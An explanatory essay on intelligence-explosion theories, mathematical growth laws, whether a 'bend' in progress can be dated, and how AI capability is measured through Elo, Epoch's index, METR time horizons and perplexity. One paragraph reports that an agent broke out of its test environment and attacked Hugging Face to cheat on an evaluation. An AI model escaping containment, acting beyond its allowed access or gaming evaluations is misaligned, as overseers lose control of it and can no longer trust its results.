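# Intelligence Explosions and Whether a Bend in Technological Growth Can Be Identified in Advance

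## What an intelligence explosion is and which growth curves describe it

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress speeds up sharply. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to the 1950s. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, and in 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described the feedback process that might allow this. Good named the process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Many people now call this or a similar event "the singularity", after the mathematical term for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite.

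Most descriptions of an intelligence explosion contain an elbow, which is any point where someone claims that a growth curve turns sharply upward. It is hard to say in general whether these descriptions should contain one, because the writers behind the idea made different claims. Good described a feedback loop, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a limit on how far ahead people can foresee, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a smooth trend.

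### Good's feedback loop

The argument takes up only a few sentences of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper largely about how the brain works. It has four steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
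4. Each better machine is in turn a better designer, so the improvement repeats and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His forecast that someone would more likely than not build one before the twentieth century ended was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

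The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Good called unquestionable and did not defend at length. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later spelled out what it requires in *The Singularity*. He distinguishes AI at human level, AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). The argument then has three premises: there will be AI, AI will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. It also assumes that we can measure intelligence and compare it between systems, and that machines able to build better machines will do so, which a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop.

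All of this leaves open how fast the process runs. Each machine could improve on the last by a smaller and smaller step, so that the total gain stays small. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which runs away only if each event triggers more than one further event on average. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 more of similar size, one improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, and the process dies out. If each triggers an average of 1.1 more, the fiftieth round contains over a hundred improvements.

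The speed also depends on which technologies have to improve in each cycle of the loop. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a software explosion, driven by better AI software alone, from an AI-technology explosion, which also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion, which needs better chip production as well. Forethought expects the software loop to have the shortest delays and chip production the longest, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

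### Vinge's limit on foresight

Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, though the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in a related way in the 1950s. The more influential statement is Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge accepted Good's idea of a runaway and argued that it limits prediction, because the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

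The support for this is mostly analogy. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected the step from humans to a greater intelligence to be as large. He also distinguished a mind that is only faster from one that is different in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. People trying to predict what a much greater intelligence will do are roughly in the dog's position. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

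This limit applies to what happens after the transition. Vinge did date the transition itself, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, largely because computer hardware was improving steadily. He named signs that it was approaching, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs. If it was not coming, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. Yet he expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

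### Kurzweil's smooth trend

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued from the history of technology that progress speeds up because each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which speeds up progress further. Progress with any single method follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then leveling off as the method reaches its limits. By then another method has taken over. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth method to sustain the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, and argued that the succession forms one continuing trend.

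From this Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right on his assumptions. A rate that doubles every ten years would produce almost 15,000 years of progress in a century, and he thought the doubling time would shorten.

Kurzweil too used the word singularity, for the stage at which growth becomes nearly vertical. But he wrote that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite. In his view, the break exists only from the limited perspective of present-day humans. He extrapolated this smooth trend to forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains around 2049.

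The modest versions of the three ideas are broadly compatible, but the strong versions contradict one another, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman designers, assumes that those designers will not speed it up, which contradicts Good, and that we can foresee the results of their work, which contradicts Vinge. So a long and regular trend in computing is decent evidence for Kurzweil's claim, but much weaker evidence that a feedback loop is about to cause runaway growth.

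### Growth rates and logarithmic scales

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time divided by its current level. Growth at a constant growth rate is exponential, and its doubling time describes it equally well. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives examples in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. A bank account that grows by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23. Computing capacity that doubles every 18 months grows by about 60% a year. Over fifty years that comes to 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

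On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The slope of a curve on this scale is its growth rate, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. A rising growth rate bends the line upward, and a falling one flattens it.

In Kurzweil's example, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, which everyone noticed. Both are fourfold increases, so they have the same height on a logarithmic chart, but on an ordinary chart the later one is a thousand times taller.

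### Five growth laws

In the formulas below, x is the level of some quantity, t is time, and x₀ is the level at the start.

Linear growth adds the same amount b in every period, so x = x₀ + bt. Its percentage growth rate falls as x rises, because b becomes a smaller share of x.

Exponential growth has a constant growth rate g: x = x₀e^(gt).

In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, at a rate k: x = x₀ exp[(g/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]. Kurzweil prefers this description of computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines on a logarithmic chart and found that the line curved upward instead of being straight. He estimated that the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001.

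Kurzweil also offered a small model of the cause. It assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential. (Kurzweil's printed solution for this case simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but his equations do give a double exponential.) The formula he fitted to twentieth-century data is also a double exponential, with a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and a little over one year in 2000.

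Hyperbolic growth is faster still. It follows x = C/(t* − t)^p, where C and p are positive constants. As t approaches the date t*, called a finite-time singularity, the denominator goes to zero and x goes to infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must stop applying before t*.

A thought experiment that Chalmers calls the "speed explosion" shows how a curve like this could arise. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so the model has infinitely many doublings within four years. If the starting speed is 1, the curve 4/(4 − t) gives the speed at each doubling, where t is the time in years.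 Chalmers notes that physics would stop the process at some point, though perhaps only at speeds far beyond the human range.

Double exponential and hyperbolic growth are both super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising without limit. Only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Felten doubted that either was a useful description of the world, since virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population had done so for most of history, with growth rates rising from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano agreed that this cannot continue forever, but thought it an open question whether growth could reach 10% or 100% a year before hitting limits.

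Logistic growth has such a limit. It follows x = K/(1 + Ae^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate far below the ceiling, and A depends on the starting level. At first x grows almost exponentially, then it levels off as it nears K, which gives the S-curve that Kurzweil saw in individual technologies.

Every curve in the table starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year. The double exponential's growth rate rises by a factor of about 1.02 each year. The hyperbolic curve has p = 1 and reaches infinity in year 50, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

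| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| 40 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 49 | 1.98 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50.00 | 2.48 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 7.39 | 595 | no value | 5.06 |
| 200 | 5.00 | 54.6 | about 2 × 10²³ | no value | 9.04 |

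After five years, all five levels are within about 1% of one another. The double exponential and hyperbolic curves are only 2% apart in year 20, but by year 50 the hyperbolic curve is infinite. The exponential and logistic curves stay within 5% of each other for forty years, although only the logistic curve has a ceiling.

### Three questions about the bend

Several people in the technology industry think the turn has already come. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained the singularity as the point at which the technology can improve itself, which is close to Good's loop. The payments company Stripe told investors that the singularity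 began on January 1, 2026, according to TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026).

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge to an audience of economists and bankers that October. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, said that convincing evidence had arrived during the year and forecast that science as a whole would speed up. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, describes what such leaders have in mind as a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up, a definition that depends on people as much as on the technology.

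Stripe's date makes sense only if the curve has an elbow there. Does it have one? If so, could anyone have predicted the date from the earlier part of the curve or from an understanding of what drives it? And can people recognise the elbow while it is happening, or only years later, once the curves have diverged?

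## Deciding what would count as an elbow

To check a date like Stripe's, you need a definition of an elbow that gives everyone the same answer. The point where the line on a chart bends most sharply doesn't work for exponential growth, because its location depends on how someone drew the chart.

### Why an exponential has no elbow of its own

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that information technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", which he defined as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He thought the trend becomes explosive shortly afterward. The book marks the knee on a chart with linear scales, where time runs from 0 to 10 and technological capability from 0 to 160.

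We can work out exactly where such a knee will appear. Take a quantity that grows as e^(kt), and draw T years of it in a square frame, with zero at the bottom and the final level at the top. Let s be the number of years before the right-hand edge. At that point the height of the curve, as a share of the frame, is e^(−ks), and its slope on the paper is m = kTe^(−ks). The standard measure of how sharply a line bends is its curvature, which here comes to kTm/(1 + m²)^(3/2). This is largest when m = 1/√2, where the line climbs at about 35 degrees. Solving for s gives

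s = ln(√2·kT)/k.

The formula depends on the growth rate and the length of the window, but not on the calendar date. At 7% growth and a 100-year window, s is about 33 years. So a chart from 1900 to 2000 has its knee in 1967, one from 1926 to 2026 has it in 1993, and one from 1950 to 2050 has it in 2017, even if all three show the same quantity growing at a steady 7%.

The knee's position also depends on the length and shape of the chart. At the same growth rate, the knee falls 23 years before the end of a 50-year window and 43 years before the end of a 200-year window. If the window is shorter than about ten years, the knee falls outside the chart. Drawing the chart twice as wide as it is tall moves the knee one doubling time, or about ten years, closer to the right-hand edge.

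An exponential has no inflection point, though some people use that term for the spot where it seems to turn. An inflection point is where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other, and an exponential bends upward everywhere. *The Inflection Point of the Exponential Function* demonstrates the illusion by plotting e^x between 0 and 2, where the curve seems to turn at about x = 1. (The formula above gives 0.96 for a square frame.) A plot over a wider range puts the apparent turn further to the right.

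The knee's position depends on the choice of units even when the curve measures something real, such as money. If the knee is defined as the moment when a growing sum starts to gain one unit a year, then at 7% growth, counting in thousands of dollars instead of dollars delays it by 99 years.

Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the knee disappears. Double exponential growth, which Kurzweil could say he had in mind, still has a knee on that scale, because its logarithm is an ordinary exponential plus a constant. That knee also moves with the window, for the same reason as before.

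### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded that if the near-vertical part of an exponential appears at whatever end point you choose, the singularity will look near to everyone who plots the curve, whenever they live. Kelly later added drawings by Philip Winston, the first of which has a vertical stretch 30 years ahead. When the chart is extended by ten years, that stretch becomes part of the flat section, and a new vertical stretch appears after it.

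Altman described the same effect in the essay where he announced that the takeoff had started. He wrote that the curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. If that is right, the start of the takeoff cannot be a bend in the curve, so he must have meant something else when he said it had started.

Kelly also criticised Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the pace of major events in biological and technological history. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity seemed to be happening right then. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due that year.

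Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension invalid. He argued that you can extend a straight line into the future only if the time axis is an ordinary one, and that even then you have to check that the technologies behind the trend will not run out. He is right, but this also means the chart cannot supply a date for the singularity. Kurzweil accepted this, saying that such charts were meant only to show that the pace of major changes had sped up.

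In his main reply, he agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but wrote that smooth growth is still explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels". His example was again the internet, whose early doublings had interested only a few thousand scientists.

This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that the curve bends with the claim that it reaches a level that matters for some reason outside the curve. Kurzweil's own parable of the lily pads shows the difference. The owner of a lake sees that the pads cover less than 1% of it and goes away for a few weeks. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. The pads double at a steady rate throughout, but because the lake has a fixed size, the owner could have used that rate to calculate when they would cover it.

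To make the same calculation for technology, someone has to say what level corresponds to the size of the lake. An error in that level matters less when growth is faster. If the true level is ten times higher than you assumed, the date comes 33 years later at 7% growth, but only about three years later for something that doubles every year. So the reply works fairly well for quantities like computing power, provided that someone names the level in advance.

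It does not save the claim that growth becomes explosive after the knee, because the growth rate is the same before and after. "Noticeable" is also a poor guide to the level, since those few thousand scientists had noticed the early network perfectly well. (For Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the knee is roughly where an S-curve starts to fall below its exponential, which would make it a sign of slowing.)

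Kelly's objection is limited too, because it works only for smooth exponentials. A reader pointed this out when Kelly republished the essay in 2026. The objection does not rule out a phase transition, in which a system's rules change abruptly while the underlying variable changes smoothly, as when cooling water freezes. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two, and wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now".

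The scale argument therefore shows that steady exponential growth has no knee, but not that growth is steady or will remain so. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) starts from the premise that the singularity continues an acceleration that began with evolution. That may be true, but only data on growth rates can establish it.

### Why a hyperbola has no moment of take-off

Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, argued that hyperbolic growth has no moment of take-off either, even though its growth rate rises. He studied human population and the world economy, and considers the growth of both hyperbolic for most of history.

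Nielsen uses the simplest hyperbola, S = 1/(a − ct), where S is the size of the population or economy and a and c are constants. Its reciprocal, 1/S = a − ct, is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. If growth had suddenly sped up at some date, the line would bend there, and it does not. The growth rate, cS, is proportional to size in the slow centuries as well as the fast ones. The doubling time is always half the time left before the singularity. In one of Nielsen's examples, it is 540 years in the year 1000 and 40 years in the year 2000.

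On an ordinary chart a hyperbola still seems to turn a corner, but the corner's position depends on where the chart ends. The hyperbolic curve in the table of growth laws reaches infinity in year 50. If you draw it in a square frame up to year 40, the sharpest bend is at year 30. If you redraw it to fit the same frame up to year 49, the sharpest bend is at year 43.

Nielsen goes further and concludes that the slow and the fast growth must have the same mechanism. This does not follow, since different causes can produce the same curve. His reciprocal plot also makes recent changes hard to see. If the curve in the example reached 25 instead of 50 in year 49, its reciprocal would be 0.04 instead of 0.02, a difference of 2% of the chart's height. So a line that looks straight is fairly good evidence against a sudden change long ago, but weak evidence against one in the last few years.

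### Five definitions that survive

At least five definitions of an elbow survive these objections, because none of them depends on the window or on the shape of the frame. (They can all give different dates if someone swaps one measure of progress for another, which is a separate problem.)

| Possible elbow | Does it depend on how the graph is drawn? | What data would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend break | Only on the choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale | Measurements on both sides of the date that two straight lines fit clearly better than one |
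| Change of growth law | No | Growth rates over a wide range of levels, with a new relation between rate and level |
| Fixed capability level passed | No | One reliable measurement above the level |
| Growth rate above a stated threshold | No | Measurements far enough apart to outweigh their errors |
| Finite-time singularity | No | A close fit to a hyperbola, which gives the date by extrapolation |

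A trend break is a date at which the slope of a fitted trend changes. A break from 7% to 14% growth a year about doubles the slope on a logarithmic scale and cuts the doubling time from about ten years to five. Testing for a break on an ordinary scale doesn't work for exponential growth, because two straight lines always fit an exponential better than one, and the date where they meet depends on the period chosen. Hyperbolic growth creates the same problem on a logarithmic scale, where it curves gradually upward. A test on a logarithmic scale therefore assumes that growth is roughly exponential on each side of the break. Finding a break doesn't show that an explosion will follow, because growth may just continue at the new rate.

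A change of growth law, for example from exponential to hyperbolic, is closer to Good's feedback loop, in which the growth rate comes to depend on how capable the machines are. A plot of the growth rate against the level would show such a change. Exponential growth gives a flat line, Nielsen's hyperbola gives a line that rises in proportion to the level, and logistic growth gives a line that falls. A switch from exponential to hyperbolic growth would therefore appear as a flat line that starts to rise.

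Such a switch may be hard to date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions models that mix human and AI labour, where AI's share rises as it becomes more efficient, so the change is gradual. Even a sudden switch can be invisible at first. If the hyperbola starts with the same growth rate as the exponential it replaces, neither the level nor the growth rate jumps. In the table of growth laws, the hyperbola is only 12% higher than the exponential after twenty years.

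Altman's announcement of a takeoff makes most sense as a claim of this kind. He wrote that scientists report being two or three times more productive with AI, and called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". This is some evidence the feedback loop has begun, but it does not establish that the growth law has changed, because a weak loop might add little to progress.

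The third definition is a fixed capability level, and Kurzweil's knee reduces to this. A reader of Felten's post for Princeton CITP proposed one version, in which the singularity comes when machines surpass human intelligence and can build ever better machines, however fast or slow the improvement. It is easy to establish when the level is passed if the level is precise and there is a good test for it. But passing it doesn't reveal the growth rate, since even linear growth passes any level eventually.

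When a level is vague, measurements can't settle disputes about whether it has been reached. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described how an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Altman said within days that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. The models were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman could accept all of these facts and keep his view, because he has a much lower bar in mind.

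A growth-rate threshold is closer to what many researchers mean by an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) discusses one such description, in which AI progress speeds up so much that years of advances happen within months. Testing this requires specific numbers, such as three years of advances in four months, which would be nine times the old rate. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but once someone has stated it, everyone with the same data gets the same date. Steady exponential growth never crosses a threshold above its own rate, while Nielsen's hyperbola passes growth of 10% a year ten years before its singularity and 100% a year one year before.

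Measurement error makes the crossing slow to confirm. If each measurement is typically off by about 10%, a growth rate calculated from two measurements a year apart is uncertain by around 14 percentage points. With five years between them, the uncertainty falls to about 3 points, but by then the crossing may have happened up to five years earlier.

A finite-time singularity is the only one of the five whose curve specifies a date. Suppose a technology level A starts at 1 and grows by cA^(1+ε) a year, where c is the initial growth rate and ε measures how strongly progress feeds back on itself. If ε is positive, A becomes infinite after 1/(εc) years. If growth starts at 2% a year, that is 50 years when ε is 1 and 100 years when ε is 0.5. So the date depends heavily on ε, which is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve.

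Growth has to leave the curve before that date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth might still follow the hyperbola across an enormous range of capability first. In the 50-year example, a ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would stop the growth only 18 days before the singularity. But growth can leave the curve much sooner. The hyperbola that Nielsen fits to recent centuries of world population reaches infinity in 2037, and he finds that the population began to depart from it around 1950.

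A single curve can have an elbow at different dates, or none, depending on the definition. The hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 50 passes a growth rate of 10% in year 40 and ten times its starting level in year 45. An elbow defined by that growth rate therefore comes five years before one defined by that level. If an elbow requires a change in the growth law, the hyperbola has none, because it follows the same law throughout.

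Public claims about AI mix the definitions in much the same way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which is a change in what drives growth. It also quotes Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, as saying that we are in the singularity and that "AI is already superhuman at many things", which is a claim about a capability level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "the AI exponential". If he means that literally, the growth rate is constant, and an elbow could only be defined by a capability level.

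## Choosing what to measure

Whether AI progress is exponential, as Amodei's phrase suggests, depends on what you measure. Accurate charts of the same improvement can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

### Chess ratings and odds of winning

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one player beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

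| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord objects to papers that describe chess AI as improving only linearly. Its Elo rating grows linearly, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same data could also be described as exponential progress. The odds of winning grow exponentially at about 33% a year, while the share of games won levels off.

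A change of scale can therefore create or remove a gradual acceleration, but it affects a sudden break less. If the program switches from gaining 50 points a year to gaining 100, the slope doubles at that moment on all three measures. Researchers can't observe a slope at a single moment, though, so they fit a line to months or years of data on each side of the break. Over periods that long, the choice of scale matters again.

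### How Epoch builds its index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and it usually stops being useful within a few years. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, is typical. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, where random guessing would score 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

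Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, joins many benchmarks into one long scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time, using one formula:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. An early version covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

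In this small example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and model A's capability is set at zero:

| Model | Easier benchmark (D = 0) | Harder benchmark (D = 2) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 88% | 4 |

Models A and C have only the harder benchmark in common, but B's scores on both benchmarks determine how much harder it is. The formula then predicts that C would score 98% on the easier one. On that benchmark, the step from A to B is 38 points and the step from B to C is only 10, yet the two steps are equal on the index.

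The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare models from different years that never took the same test. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so it can't show that one model is 50% more capable than another, and percentage growth rates and thresholds based on them are meaningless. Slopes in points per year are meaningful if you accept the index's formula. On Epoch AI's original scale, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index and puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158.

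Epoch also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks and that a single number oversimplifies. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's switch to a Bayesian model for the index, which should make the uncertainty estimates better justified.

Better statistics can't make up for questions that are too easy. When a model's capability matches a benchmark's difficulty, one more unit of capability raises its score from 50% to 73%. For a model already four units above that level, the same gain raises the score from 98.2% to 99.3%, a change easily lost in noise. The newest models are in that position on many older benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

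### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours. It collects tasks that call on skills for research or software engineering, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is Epoch's formula with log t as the difficulty and log h as the capability.

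A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 should succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. For an 80% success rate, the tasks can be no longer than about 24 minutes.

The horizon describes how long the work takes people, though the model may finish much faster. The horizon therefore depends on which people METR hires. If they had all worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be unchanged.

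A doubling of the time horizon has a clearer meaning than a gain in ECI points because time has a true zero. On an ordinary chart, time horizons curve upward while the ECI rises fairly steadily. Much of this difference comes from the scale of the axis. When Epoch AI compared the two measures, it took the logarithm of the time horizon to make the trend roughly linear.

METR has run short of difficult tasks as well. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. The longest tasks take 16 hours, and Ord points out that METR does not consider the current version valid for horizons beyond that. If a model with the slope above completed 80% of the 16-hour tasks, the formula would give it a horizon of 80 hours, but METR would have no 80-hour task to check this against. Even the revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, has relatively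 few tasks that still test the latest models, according to METR (2026), so a few lucky successes can change the estimate substantially. Longer tasks are expensive to add because timing a one-month task takes a month of somebody's work.

### When a measure goes to infinity

Ord also worked out which claims about growth stay true when the measure changes. He calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. If one reaches infinity at a finite date, the other does so at the same date, so whether growth is singular (reaches infinity at a finite date) does not depend on which you use. Whether growth is super-exponential does depend on that choice, because the logarithm of a double exponential is only an exponential.

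This result is real, but it is hard to use on data. The hyperbola in the table of growth laws has a value of 50 one year before its singularity, so its base-10 logarithm is only 1.7 at that point. The logarithm doesn't pass 10 until the last fifth of a second before the singularity.

Many measures are dissimilar enough that one can go to infinity while the other does nothing remarkable. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI system fails at a rate of 10% per working hour, and the rate falls by one percentage point a year, the mean time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five years and 100 hours after nine. It passes 1,000 hours about five weeks before the end of the tenth year, and then becomes infinite. After t years it is 100/(10 − t) hours, which is a hyperbola. Over the same ten years,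 hourly reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. Changing the coordinates does not remove the infinity at the centre.

METR's time horizon is rather like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's set, however long, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A date extrapolated from a hyperbola fitted to time horizons is therefore at best a forecast of flawless software work. Computing efficiency is also a limited measure, because unlimited computing power might not help with work whose quality nobody can check automatically.

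### The case against any vertical axis

A harsher criticism is that there is no good scale for capability. Tests can rank models but can't measure the gaps between them. Chess is an exception because skill at chess is almost the same thing as winning. Most work isn't a contest, and a model that beats another on 999 of 1,000 coding problems is not a thousand times better at coding.

The gaps between models on the ECI depend on the assumed formula. Models A, B and C are evenly spaced in the example because the formula uses a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve might fit real scores equally well but space the models differently. The time horizon has a natural unit, but treating capability as proportional to it leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719, so that single update would have added more capability than the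 whole history of computing before it. Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids this problem, but also turns exponential progress into linear progress.

Employers pay for time, so the length of a task is a reasonable unit of usefulness. But how much a model's work is worth is a different question from how capable the model is.

An elbow in a benchmark trend may come from the measure itself. Epoch finds that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and regards a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon that October as consistent with it. But both may come from the same measurement artefact. At about that time, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and benchmark designers turned to multi-step problems in maths and code. Such problems widen the gaps between models' scores because errors compound across steps. If a model's reliability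 per step rises from 95% to 98%, its score rises by three points on one-step tasks, but from 36% to 67% on twenty-step tasks.

METR's task set also joins very short, easy tasks to much longer ones. Because METR fits one slope across both, steady progress could look like acceleration when models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Epoch estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for much of the effect if the formula is about right. Reasoning models may also have been a real advance. Still, two indices that changed their mix of tasks in the same way are weaker evidence than two independent measurements.

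### The dispute over perplexity

AI developers can avoid the shortage of hard questions by using a measure that doesn't need any. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in November that developers compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text.

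*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a language model's loss, or log-perplexity. You give the model some text, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that came next, and average the results. A lower loss is better. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the loss is about 1.46. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 4.3, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

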